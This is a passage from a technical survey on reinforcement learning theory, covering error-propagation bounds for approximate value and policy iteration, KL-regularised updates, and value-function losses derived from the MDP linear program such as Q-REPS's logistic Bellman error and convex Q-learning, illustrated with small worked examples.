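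Changing the policy can also avoid the second factor. A lemma in the survey by Jiang and Xie covers policies that use a different Q-function at each step. Suppose the first action is greedy for $Q_J$, the second for $Q_{J-1}$, and so on. Each round's error then enters at exactly one step, and the three-bracket proof bounds regret by $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ plus a term that vanishes as $J$ grows. This policy requires storing the Q-function from every round.

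### From the largest error to an average over the data

Regression minimises the average squared error over the data, which doesn't control the largest error. A fit with a tiny average error can be far off at a rare state-action pair. According to *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration*, Munos derived error-propagation bounds for approximate value iteration in 2005, and Munos and Szepesvári proved finite-sample guarantees in 2008. These bounds depend on a weighted average of the errors instead of the largest one, so they can use the kind of error that regression minimises.

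Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give a current version. Let $\|e_j\|_\varrho$ be the root mean squared error under the data distribution $\varrho$, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest reward. If $Q_0 = 0$, the average of $Q^* - Q^{\pi_J}$ over a chosen test distribution is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\, C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_j\|e_j\|_\varrho \;+\; \frac{4\gamma^{J+1}R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

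The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is a weighted average of coefficients $c_m$, one for each number of steps $m$, with weights proportional to $m\gamma^{m-1}$. Following a sequence of $m$ policies from the test distribution gives a distribution over state-action pairs, and $c_m$ is the root mean square, over the data, of the ratio of that distribution to $\varrho$, for the worst sequence of policies. If that sequence ends in a single pair that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is 100 there and zero elsewhere, so $c_m = 10$. At a discount factor of 0.99, the weighted average of $m$ is 199, so coverage matters most for states that are hundreds of steps away.

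Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and each fit is off by 1 at one state-action pair in 40,000 and exact elsewhere. The classical bound on the shortfall is 180, which is useless when no return exceeds 10. The root mean squared error is 0.005, so with $C = 2$ the weighted bound is 1.8.

The second term depends only on the number of rounds. At a discount factor of 0.99 with rewards up to 1, it falls below 1 only after about 1,050 rounds, even if every regression is perfect.

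### Policy iteration and regularised updates

Value iteration is one end of a family called modified policy iteration. Each round picks the greedy policy $\pi$ for the current value function $v$, and then applies that policy's own backup $m$ times:

$$v_{k+1} = (\mathcal{T}^{\pi_{k+1}})^m v_k.$$

With $m=1$ this is value iteration, and with $m=\infty$ it is policy iteration, which evaluates each policy completely before improving it. If the running machine's estimated value is 4, operating looks better than selling, because $3 + 0.4 \times 4 = 4.6$. One backup moves the estimate to 4.6, two move it to 4.84, and infinitely many move it to the true value of 5.

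Scherrer and colleagues analysed the approximate version in 2015. They allowed an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in computing the new value function and up to $\varepsilon'$ in choosing the greedy policy. In the largest-error form, the limiting regret is at most $(2\gamma\varepsilon + \varepsilon')/(1-\gamma)^2$ for every $m$. But the error that $\varepsilon$ bounds depends on $m$. For $m=1$ it is the distance from a one-step backup of a known function, and for $m=\infty$ it is the error in the estimated value of the current policy.

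Many recent algorithms also regularise the policy, for example by rewarding randomness (entropy) or penalising departures from the previous policy. These departures are usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin extended the analysis to such algorithms by subtracting a penalty $\Omega(\pi)$ inside the Bellman operator. The regularised operator still shrinks differences by a factor of $\gamma$, so error-propagation proofs also apply to the regularised return.

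A fixed regulariser also changes which policy is optimal. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin bound the resulting loss by the range of the penalty divided by $1-\gamma$. With four actions, an entropy penalty at temperature 0.01 has a range of $0.01 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.014$. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is therefore at most 1.4, compared with a maximum return of 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

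*On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* (2019) recovers the unregularised problem differently, by treating the regulariser as a source of evaluation and improvement errors. The sum in step 2 above discounts old errors, so the regulariser's effect disappears if the regularisation fades out over the rounds.

### How KL regularisation averages the errors

A KL penalty on changes of policy has a further benefit. With penalty weight $\lambda$, the best regularised update multiplies the old action probabilities by $e^{Q_k/\lambda}$. Starting from a uniform policy, repeated updates give

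$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^{k}Q_j(s,a)\Big).$$

The policy therefore depends on the average of all the Q-functions so far, and errors with opposite signs can cancel in that average. *Leverage the Average* (2020), by Vieillard and colleagues, turns this into a theorem. When the KL penalty is the only regulariser,

$$\|Q^* - Q^{\pi_{k+1}}\| \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\|\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}e_j\Big\| + \text{a term that shrinks like } 1/k.$$

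The horizon now multiplies the errors only once, and the bound uses the norm of the average error instead of the sum of the norms. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the error at every state-action pair is 0.1 in odd rounds and −0.1 in even rounds. The classical bound is 1,980, while the error term in the KL bound is zero after an even number of rounds. If the error is instead 0.1 at the same pairs in every round, nothing cancels and that term is 20.

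*Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) points out that errors cancel only under particular conditions, such as having mean zero given everything that happened before. The average also gives early rounds full weight, although errors are usually largest then. Suppose the error is 1 in the first ten rounds and 0.01 in the next ninety, always with the same sign. The plain average is 0.109. *Geometric Value Iteration* uses a larger penalty $\lambda_j$ in rounds with larger errors, which reduces their influence because each error's weight is proportional to $1/\lambda_j$. If the penalty is twenty times as large in the first ten rounds, the weighted average falls to about 0.015.

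Successive neural networks train on overlapping data from a replay buffer (a store of past transitions), so their errors are correlated and may not cancel. *StaQ* (2025) tests this on Pendulum and MountainCar, two small control problems where software can compute the exact Q-function. As training went on, the largest entry of a weighted average of the last $M$ evaluation errors became smaller than the largest entry of the latest error. This shows some cancellation in practice, but it doesn't show that the errors average out to zero, and the check requires knowing the exact Q-function.

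### Does the training loss measure the tracked error?

Bas-Serrano and colleagues direct their criticism at this line of work, naming the papers by Scherrer, Geist, Vieillard and their colleagues. We can test the criticism for fixed-target regression with a short calculation.

Let $Y = r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_{j-1}(s',a')$ be the target computed from the frozen function. Its average for a given state and action is the backup $\mathcal{T}^*Q_{j-1}(s,a)$. Split the prediction error into two parts:

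$$Q - Y = \big(Q - \mathcal{T}^*Q_{j-1}\big) + \big(\mathcal{T}^*Q_{j-1} - Y\big).$$

The second part averages to zero at every state-action pair, so the cross term disappears when one squares the sum and takes expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q-Y)^2\big] = \|Q - \mathcal{T}^*Q_{j-1}\|_\varrho^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\,|\,s,a)\big].$$

Because the variance depends only on the frozen function, the excess loss over the best possible predictor equals the square of the error that the weighted theorem tracks. Jiao and colleagues base their analysis of fitted Q-iteration on this identity.

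In the machine example, if the estimate for operating is frozen at its correct value of 5, the targets are 7 and 3 with equal probability, so a new estimate $x$ has a loss of $(x-5)^2 + 4$. At $x = 4.9$ the loss is 4.01, which is 0.01 above its minimum, and the error that the guarantees track has magnitude 0.1. If $x$ instead appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, the mean squared TD error is smallest at $x = 3.46$.

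So the loss isn't a proxy here, at least in expectation and in the weighted norm. That criticism does apply to residual minimisation, and it partly applies to theorems about the largest error, because the mean squared error can be small while the largest error is large. With KL regularisation, the losses measure the size of each round's error but not how far the errors cancel, so two runs with identical losses can have very different average errors.

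Jiao and colleagues then bound the expected squared error of each round by three terms:

- **Approximation error:** the squared distance from the backup to the nearest function in the class.
- **Statistical error:** twice the largest gap, over the class, between the loss on the sample and the expected loss.
- **Optimisation error:** measured here on the training loss.

Together with the weighted bound, this gives fitted Q-iteration a guarantee relating optimisation error to policy quality, as Bas-Serrano and colleagues prove for their own loss. The optimisation error must be very small for the guarantee to be useful, because the bound contains its square root. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the other two terms are zero, and coverage is perfect ($C=1$). Ignoring the term for finitely many rounds, keeping the shortfall below 5 out of a possible 100 then requires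 an optimisation error below about $6\times10^{-8}$ in every round.

The statistical requirements can be just as demanding. For networks with bounded weights, Jiao and colleagues derive a bound that shrinks roughly as $n^{-\beta/(4\beta+2d+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of transitions per round, $d$ is the dimension of the state-action input and $\beta$ is the smoothness of the backups. With $d=4$ and $\beta=1$, the exponent is $1/14$, so halving the bound takes about 16,000 times as much data. The result also assumes a fresh dataset for every round and exact minimisation of the training loss.

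### When the function class doesn't contain the backup

If the function class can't represent the backup, its lowest loss is above the noise level, so even perfect optimisation leaves an error that the guarantees track. Repeated updates can then amplify that error. The standard example, due to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, has two states and no choices. Both states lead to the second state and all rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. The function class has one parameter $w$ and assigns the two states the values $w$ and $2w$, which are exactly right at $w=0$.

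If $w$ starts at 1, with a discount factor of 0.99 and equal amounts of data from both states, each state's backup is $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$. No value of $w$ gives both states the same nonzero value, and the least-squares fit is $w = 1.188$. Each further round multiplies $w$ by 1.188, so after 40 rounds it is nearly 1,000.

The optimisation error is zero in each of these rounds, but the tracked error is not. In the first round the fit misses the two backups by −0.79 and 0.40, and the misses grow in proportion to $w$. The error-propagation theorem still holds, but the error it takes as input grows without limit. *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration* describes the general mechanism, in which the backup shrinks differences but fitting the result with linear features can stretch them by more than the backup shrank them.

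Most guarantees rule this out by assuming that the class is complete, meaning that every backup stays inside it. Jiang and Xie stress that a richer class can violate this assumption more than a smaller one. In the example, the class containing only the zero function is complete. Adding all multiples of $(1, 2)$ makes it incomplete, and adding a second feature makes it complete again, because the class then contains every function on the two states. Although a larger class never approximates the target worse in supervised learning, an engineer who sees a poor fit here can't be sure that a bigger network will help.

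The assumption holds, for example, when the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in known features of the state and action, because the backup of any function is then linear in the same features.

The assumption is still standard in recent theory. *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (Tan, Fan and Wei, 2025) assumes an auxiliary class that contains all the backups its algorithms need. If the critic learns the optimal Q-function, the class only has to contain one backup of each candidate. If the critic follows the actor's changing policy over $T$ rounds, the class must contain the results of $T$ successive backups under any sequence of allowed policies, which usually makes it far larger.

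Fathi and Lee (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning*, instead enlarge the function class during the computation by adding the backup of the current estimate as a new feature in each round. In the two-state example, that feature is constant, and together with $(1,2)$ it can represent every function on the two states. They prove that the method converges to the optimal value function when it uses a linear program that requires the transition probabilities and a constraint for every state-action pair. When the method samples the constraints, they prove only that it stops after finitely many rounds, not that it reaches the optimum.

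### When the data come from the wrong distribution

The result in the two-state example also depends on the data. Suppose the data follow the discounted occupancy measure of a process that starts in the first state, so that 1% comes from the first state and 99% from the second. The regression then weights the second state much more heavily, and each round multiplies $w$ by about 0.992. The estimate therefore converges to zero, even though the function class and exact optimisation are unchanged.

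Distribution mismatch matters even when the function class contains every backup. If some sequence of policies reaches a state-action pair that is missing from the data, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee, even though the loss can equal the noise level in every round.

### When evaluation runs to a fixed point

Each round of policy iteration looks for a function that satisfies the current policy's Bellman equation. If a single regression fits this function with the candidate in both the prediction and the target, the double-sampling problem returns. The criticism by Bas-Serrano and colleagues is correct for this way of evaluating a policy.

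To remove the bias, Jiao and colleagues use a form of Antos and colleagues' auxiliary-function remedy, fitting a second function to the same targets and subtracting its loss, which contains the same variance. In the machine example, the loss at the misleading estimate of 3.46 is 2.77, and the best second function has a loss of 1.92. The difference of 0.85 is the squared Bellman error. At the correct estimate of 5, both losses are 4, so the corrected loss is zero, lower than at 3.46.

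Jiao and colleagues bound the final policy's shortfall in terms of this corrected loss, again with a factor of the horizon squared. The second function's class must approximate the backups well, which is another form of the completeness assumption. The bounds for each round must also hold simultaneously for all the policies the algorithm produces, which is harder to ensure when every round reuses the same data.

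The variance problem disappears when the model is known, because one can then compute the residual directly. This is common in continuous-time control, where the Hamilton–Jacobi equation takes the place of the Bellman equation. *Finite-difference neural policy iteration for high-dimensional degenerate Hamilton--Jacobi equations* (2026) bounds the squared error after $n$ rounds by

$$\tfrac73\, e^{\kappa T}\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{n}\rho^{\,n-m}S_m + \rho^n\Phi_0\Big).$$

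$S_m$ is the sum of the squared errors in round $m$, including the residual of the equation, $\Phi_0$ measures the error of the initial guess, and $T$ is the length of the task. One can choose any $\rho$ between 0 and 1. With $\rho = \tfrac12$, an error made ten rounds ago counts about a thousandth as much as a new one. A smaller $\rho$ gives old errors even less weight but increases $\kappa$. Since $\kappa$ is always above 3, the factor in front is at least 47 when $T = 1$ and grows exponentially with $T$.

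*Policy and Value Iteration for Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Control* (2026) similarly bounds the shortfall of the deployed policy round by round for entropy-regularised control, treating errors in solving the evaluation equation separately from errors in fitting the policy. The weights on past rounds have a finite sum, so if the errors in each round are bounded, their accumulated effect is too.

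## How can a value-function loss be derived from the return itself?

A value-function loss can be derived from the return by writing return maximisation as an optimisation over occupancy measures, penalising large departures from a reference policy, and taking the dual. The dual's variables are value functions, and its minimum equals the maximum penalised return. The logistic Bellman error of Bas-Serrano and colleagues is derived this way, so it is an exact loss for the penalised return, but the penalty shifts its minimiser away from the true Q-function.

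### The linear program behind an MDP

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Manne (1959), in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, showed that one can solve an infinite-horizon decision problem this way by treating the joint probability of each state and decision as an unknown. In the 1960 version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, he used inventory control as his example and noted that dynamic and linear programming are closely related.

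For a discounted MDP the unknowns are the entries of the occupancy measure $\mu$. Let $\nu_0$ be the distribution of the starting state. The program is

$$\max_{\mu\ge0}\;\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,\mu(s',a')\;\text{ for every } s.$$

The objective is the normalised return. The constraint requires the discounted time spent in each state to equal the share that starts there plus the discounted share that arrives through transitions. Every $\mu$ that satisfies it is the occupancy measure of the policy $\pi(a|s)=\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$.

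For the machine, the constraint on the running state reduces to $0.6\,\mu_{\text{operate}}+\mu_{\text{sell}}=0.2$, and the objective is $3\mu_{\text{operate}}+4\mu_{\text{sell}}$. Always operating gives $\mu_{\text{operate}}=\tfrac13$ and an objective of 1, as before, while selling at once gives $\mu_{\text{sell}}=0.2$ and an objective of 0.8.

Every linear program has a dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here there is one constraint per state, so the dual variables form a function $V(s)$:

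$$\min_V\;(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)V(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\;\text{ for every } s,a.$$

The dual minimises the starting value, subject to the constraint that no action can improve on the value of any state. For the machine, with the stopped state at 0, the constraints are $V\ge3+0.4V$ and $V\ge4$. The smallest solution is 5, and $0.2\times5=1$ matches the maximum of the original program. The optimal value function always solves the dual, so the Bellman equation follows here from maximising the return. But the dual has a hard constraint for every state-action pair, so it isn't yet a loss that gradient descent can minimise.

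### Relative entropy policy search

A penalty on $\mu$ turns those hard constraints into a smooth term. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) introduced an algorithm of this kind, REPS, though its aim was to keep each new policy close to the data, because a policy that only takes the best observed actions stops exploring too early. REPS maximises the average reward per step while limiting the KL divergence between the new state-action distribution and the observed one.

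The discounted version is easier to compare with Q-REPS if it has a penalty instead of a limit. Subtract $\tfrac1\eta\sum\mu\log(\mu/\mu_0)$ from the return, where $\mu_0$ is the reference distribution and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. Write $b_V(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s)$ for the amount by which a pair violates its constraint in the dual. For any fixed $V$, the best distribution is proportional to $\mu_0e^{\eta b_V}$. Substituting it leaves the unconstrained loss

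$$\mathcal G_{\text{REPS}}(V)=\frac1\eta\log\sum_{s,a}\mu_0(s,a)\,e^{\eta b_V(s,a)}+(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)V(s),$$

which Pacchiano, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Near Optimal Policy Optimization via REPS*, give with an extra constant. The first term is a soft maximum of the violations, and the second is the objective of the linear program. In the original version with a limit, one also solves for $\eta$ instead of choosing it.

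The loss is convex, but the policy that comes with it is hard to run:

$$\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;\mu_0(s,a)\,e^{\eta b_V(s,a)}.$$

The value function alone doesn't determine how often to choose each action, because comparing actions requires $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ for each, which depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose the machine's owner has learned that a running machine is worth 5 but doesn't know the probability $p$ that it keeps running. Operating is then worth $3+4p$, and selling is worth 4. With $\eta=1$ and equal reference weights, the owner should operate 73% of the time if $p=0.5$ but 35% if $p=0.1$.

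Peters and colleagues worked around this by averaging the sampled errors of the actions in the data. Other implementations fit a separate parametric policy, which according to Bas-Serrano and colleagues loses the theoretical guarantees of REPS. REPS still beat policy-gradient algorithms on three small test problems. In a simulation of robot table tennis, it was sensitive to its starting policy. When that policy had a success rate of about 24%, REPS stalled at about 39%, while better starting policies led to rates as high as 59%.

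### Adding a Q-function

A Q-function would remove the obstacle, because it already contains the expectation over next states. Bas-Serrano and colleagues obtain one by changing the linear program before taking the dual, and they call the resulting algorithm Q-REPS.

They start by duplicating the occupancy measure. A second variable $d$ takes over one side of the flow constraint, and a new constraint makes the copies equal:

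$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,\mu(s',a'),\qquad d(s,a)=\mu(s,a).$$

The solution is unchanged, but the new constraint has one dual variable per state-action pair, and these variables form a Q-function. The dual still minimises the starting value, now subject to $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ and $V(s)\ge Q(s,a)$. For the machine, the dual solution has $Q=5$ for operating and $Q=4$ for selling. Mehta and Meyn had proposed this duplication in 2009.

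The next change adds two penalties to the objective:

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)r(s,a)-\frac1\eta\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\log\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}-\frac1\alpha\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\log\frac{\pi_d(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}.$$

The $\eta$ term is the REPS penalty on the state-action distribution. The $\alpha$ term compares only the action probabilities of $\pi_d$, the policy recovered from $d$, with those of a reference policy $\pi_0$. This term produces a softmax policy, as shown below.

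The last change makes the problem smaller. Large problems have too many state-action pairs for a separate constraint on each, so $d$ and $\mu$ only have to agree on the averages of $m$ features $\varphi(s,a)$:

$$\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\varphi(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\varphi(s,a).$$

There are now $m$ dual variables $\theta$, and the Q-function is $Q_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot\varphi(s,a)$. Using one indicator feature per state-action pair recovers the constraint $d=\mu$. At the other extreme, a single constant feature makes $Q_\theta$ the same for every action, so the policy stays at $\pi_0$.

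With too few features, $d$ may not be the occupancy measure of any policy. Bas-Serrano and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in the features. In that case, the inflow into each state depends on $\mu$ only through its feature averages. Since $d$ has the same averages, it can replace $\mu$ in the flow constraint.

### The Lagrangian and the logistic Bellman error

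The Lagrangian adds each constraint to the objective, multiplied by its dual variable. Here $V$ belongs to the flow constraint, $\theta$ to the feature constraint, and $\rho$ to the requirement that $\mu$ sums to 1. After collecting terms,

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{s,a}\mu\,(b-\rho)+\sum_{s,a}d\,(Q_\theta-V)+(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0V+\rho-\tfrac1\eta D-\tfrac1\alpha H.$$

$D$ and $H$ are the two penalty sums. The term $b(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the Bellman error with its sign reversed, so it is positive when the estimate $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is below its backup. The derivation has three more steps.

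1. Maximise over $\mu$. Setting the derivative $b-\rho-\tfrac1\eta\log(\mu/\mu_0)$ to zero gives $\mu=\mu_0e^{\eta(b-\rho)}$. Since $\mu$ sums to 1, $\rho=\tfrac1\eta\log\sum\mu_0e^{\eta b}$. (The published proof drops the factor $1/\eta$ at this step, but the final formula includes it.)
2. Maximise over $d$. Setting $Q_\theta-V-\tfrac1\alpha\log(\pi_d/\pi_0)$ to zero gives the policy
$$\pi_\theta(a|s)=\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{\alpha(Q_\theta(s,a)-V_\theta(s))}.$$
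Since its probabilities sum to 1,
$$V_\theta(s)=\frac1\alpha\log\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{\alpha Q_\theta(s,a)}.$$
3. Substitute both results into $\mathcal L$. The sum over $\mu$ cancels against $D$ and the sum over $d$ against $H$, which leaves only $\rho$ and the starting value.

The result is the logistic Bellman error:

$$\mathcal G(\theta)=\frac1\eta\log\sum_{s,a}\mu_0(s,a)\,e^{\eta b_\theta(s,a)}+(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)V_\theta(s),\qquad b_\theta=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_\theta(s')]-Q_\theta.$$

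$V_\theta$ is a soft maximum of the Q-values. It lies between their average under $\pi_0$ and their true maximum, and a larger $\alpha$ moves it towards the maximum. For the machine's Q-values of 5 and 4 with a uniform reference, $V_\theta$ is 4.62 at $\alpha=1$ and 4.93 at $\alpha=10$.

The first term of the loss penalises estimates that are below their backups, with the most weight on the largest shortfalls. Raising every Q-value would reduce this term without limit, so the second term penalises a high value at the start. The squared Bellman error has no such second term and treats estimates above and below their backups the same way.

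Choosing an action now takes only the Q-values and the reference policy. Q-REPS repeats the minimisation, each time using the latest policy and its occupancy measure as the new references. The policy therefore depends on the sum of all the Q-functions so far, as in the KL-regularised methods in the previous section. Training still involves an expectation over next states inside $b_\theta$, which biases sample-based estimates of the loss.

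### Convexity, smoothness and gradient size

The logistic Bellman error is convex in $Q$ and in $\theta$. $V_\theta$ is convex because it is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. $b_\theta$ is also convex because $V_\theta$ enters it with a positive sign and $Q_\theta$ is linear in $\theta$. The outer soft maximum preserves convexity because it increases with each $b_\theta$. Squaring doesn't preserve convexity, as the machine example in the first section showed.

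Its gradient has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal G}{\partial Q(s,a)}=\lambda_\theta(s)\,\pi_\theta(a|s)-\mu_\theta(s,a).$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the distribution from step 1, and $\lambda_\theta(s)=(1-\gamma)\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum P(s|s',a')\mu_\theta(s',a')$ is the flow into state $s$. Both terms of the gradient are probability distributions over state-action pairs, so the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 2. The gradient of the squared error has no such limit. In fixed-target regression, it is 1,000 times as large when an estimate is off by 1,000 as when it is off by 1. Engineers often control large gradients by clipping them or using the Huber loss, and Bas-Serrano and colleagues point out that their loss needs neither.

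The loss is also smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate. Bas-Serrano and colleagues put the limit at $\alpha+\eta$, which is too low because it ignores changes in the next state's value. A counterexample has two states that lead to each other, with one action each, no rewards, equal reference weights and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$. If both values start at zero and one rises while the other falls at the same rate, the second derivative at the start is $(1+\gamma)^2\eta=3.61\eta$, whereas $\alpha+\eta$ is $2\eta$ when the two parameters are equal. A correct limit is $\alpha+(1+\gamma)^2\eta$, so a step size based on the published limit could be too large.

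| | Squared Bellman error, both sides free | Fixed-target regression | Logistic Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex in $Q$ | no | yes | yes |
| Smooth | no, because of the maximum | yes | yes |
| Gradient | grows with the error | grows with the error | entries sum to at most 2 |
| Adding a constant to $Q$ | changes the loss | changes the loss | leaves the loss unchanged |

The advantage in convexity and smoothness is therefore over residual minimisation, not over DQN with a frozen target. Convexity holds in the Q-values and in linear parameters, but with a neural network, none of the three losses is convex in the weights.

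### Adding a constant to every Q-value

Adding $c$ to every Q-value raises $V_\theta$ by $c$ in every state. Each $b_\theta$ changes by $\gamma c-c=-(1-\gamma)c$, so the first term of the loss falls by $(1-\gamma)c$. The second term rises by the same amount, so the loss doesn't change. The policy doesn't change either, because it depends only on $Q_\theta-V_\theta$.

Unlike the squared Bellman error, the loss therefore doesn't penalise a uniform overestimate. Because of this invariance, the logistic loss also has no unique minimiser when the features can represent a constant. The level of the learned Q-values then doesn't indicate how much reward to expect.

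The shift must be the same at every state-action pair. If the Q-values rise by $c$ in only one state, the action probabilities there don't change but the loss generally does. Many implementations fix the value of a terminal state at zero, which rules out even a constant shift.

### The loss in the one-state example

The MDP with one state and two actions, A paying 1 and B paying 0.9, shows how the loss compares with the quality of the policy. Set $\alpha=\eta=10$ and let both references be uniform. Because of the invariance, the loss depends only on the gap $g=Q(A)-Q(B)$:

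$$\mathcal G=0.95+0.1\log\cosh(5g)+0.1\log\cosh(0.5-5g).$$

The function $\log\cosh$ is zero at zero and grows in both directions. The first $\log\cosh$ term is smallest when the gap $g$ is 0, which corresponds to the uniform reference policy. The second is smallest when $g$ is 0.1, the true difference in value. Their sum is smallest halfway between, at $g=0.05$, where the loss is 0.9562.

In the table, the squared Bellman error uses the ordinary maximum and averages over the two actions. The return is that of the softmax policy, and its best possible value is 1.

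| Estimate for A and B | Mean squared Bellman error | Optimisation error of the logistic loss | Probability of A | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9.9 (true values) | 0 | 0.006 | 73% | 0.973 |
| 60 and 59.9 | 25 | 0.006 | 73% | 0.973 |
| 9.94 and 9.96 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 45% | 0.945 |
| 10 and 9.95 (a minimiser) | 0.001 | 0 | 62% | 0.962 |
| 10 and 9 | 0.405 | 0.805 | almost 100% | almost 1 |

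Unlike the squared Bellman error, the logistic loss prefers the shifted true values to the estimate (9.94, 9.96).

The true Q-values don't minimise the logistic loss because the loss is derived from the penalised problem. At the loss's minimum, the copies $\mu$ and $d$ must agree. For the true values, the two Bellman errors under the soft maximum are almost equal, so $\mu$ stays at its reference weights, which give A 50%. The softmax policy, and therefore $d$, gives A 73%. Reducing the gap between the Q-values to 0.05 brings both shares to 62%. Subtracting the penalties of 0.006 from that policy's normalised return of 0.962 gives the minimum of the loss, 0.956.

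So the minimiser gives a worse policy than the true Q-values, and the estimate (10, 9) gives an almost optimal policy even though its optimisation error is by far the largest. A large optimisation error can mean that the policy has moved further from the reference than the penalty favours, which may be an improvement. Within a single update, a policy with a lower optimisation error therefore doesn't necessarily have a higher return.

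Weaker penalties improve the minimiser's policy without making its Q-values accurate. In this example, the gap between the minimiser's Q-values is $0.1\,\eta/(\alpha+\eta)$, which is half the true gap whenever $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are equal. But when both are 100, the softmax policy for that gap chooses A 99.3% of the time.

### Other losses from the same linear program

Mehta and Meyn (2020), in *Convex Q-Learning*, used the duplicated program without entropy penalties. They treat the value function and the Q-function as separate unknowns and penalise violations of the constraints. For discounted rewards, the basic loss would be

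$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)V(s)+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma V(s'))^2\big]+\kappa^+\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Q(s,a)-V(s),0)^2\big].$$

The middle term is a squared Bellman error, and it is convex because the square contains no maximum over actions. The maximum isn't needed because $V$ has its own parameters and the last term keeps it from falling far below the Q-values. In the one-state example with equal data on both actions and $\kappa=\kappa^+=100$, the minimiser is $V=9.8$ with Q-values of 9.81 and 9.72. These estimates are somewhat low but rank the actions correctly. Unlike the logistic loss, this loss determines the level of the Q-values.

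Mehta and Meyn prove that a batch version of their algorithm converges to the minimum of a known convex problem if the functions are linear in their parameters and some further conditions hold. The update resembles DQN's, but if DQN converges, its limit solves a projected Bellman equation. That equation may have no solution, and a solution may not give a good policy. *Sufficient Exploration for Convex Q-learning* (2022) says the approach is appealing mainly because it gives a better understanding of what problem the algorithm is meant to solve.

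Their analysis covers deterministic systems, where the squared term has no double-sampling bias. Lu and Meyn (2023), in *Convex Q Learning in a Stochastic Environment*, extended the approach to random transitions. They require only that certain averages of the Bellman errors, taken with non-negative weights, have the right sign. The errors therefore enter linearly, and double sampling isn't needed.

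The extension also makes convex Q-learning more similar to standard Q-learning than its derivation suggests. Lu and Meyn prove that if their program has a solution, it has one for which as many weighted averages are zero as there are parameters. Standard Q-learning, when it converges, solves equations of the same kind with different weights. Lu and Meyn also propose a version that subtracts a constant from the Q-function, which leaves the greedy policy unchanged and keeps the target bounded as the discount factor approaches 1.

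A logarithmic barrier offers another way to remove the constraints. Lee, Yang and Park (2025), in *Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem*, minimise

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)Q(s,a)-\tau\sum_{s,a,a'}w(s,a,a')\log\big(Q(s,a)-r(s,a)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]\big),$$

where $\rho$ and $w$ are positive weights and $\tau$ sets the strength of the barrier. The loss rises to infinity as an estimate approaches a constraint. It is therefore infinite at the true Q-function, where the constraints for the best next actions hold with equality. It isn't defined at all for the estimate (9.94, 9.96), and it penalises a constant upward shift almost in full.

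The minimiser still approaches $Q^*$ as $\tau$ shrinks. Lee and colleagues bound its largest error by $\tau\sum w/\min\rho$. With $w=1$ and uniform $\rho$, this bound is $8\tau$ in the one-state example and $57{,}600\,\tau$ for an MDP with 30 states and 4 actions. Even in a small problem, then, the bound guarantees a small error only if the barrier is very weak.

In deep-learning experiments, the barrier loss performed about as well as DQN's usual loss on most of five control tasks and much better on CartPole. In DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm, it improved returns on four MuJoCo tasks but not on Hopper. Lee and colleagues conjecture that it helps by pushing Q-values down, which counteracts overestimation. They didn't test that explanation separately, and they note that the method needs careful tuning.

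One can also keep the entropy-style construction and change the penalty. *Dual RL* (2023) replaces the KL divergence with a general measure of difference between distributions, defined by a convex function $f$. For a policy $\pi$, the inner loss over $Q$ becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_0,a_0)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\mathcal T^\pi Q-Q}{\lambda}\Big)\Big],$$

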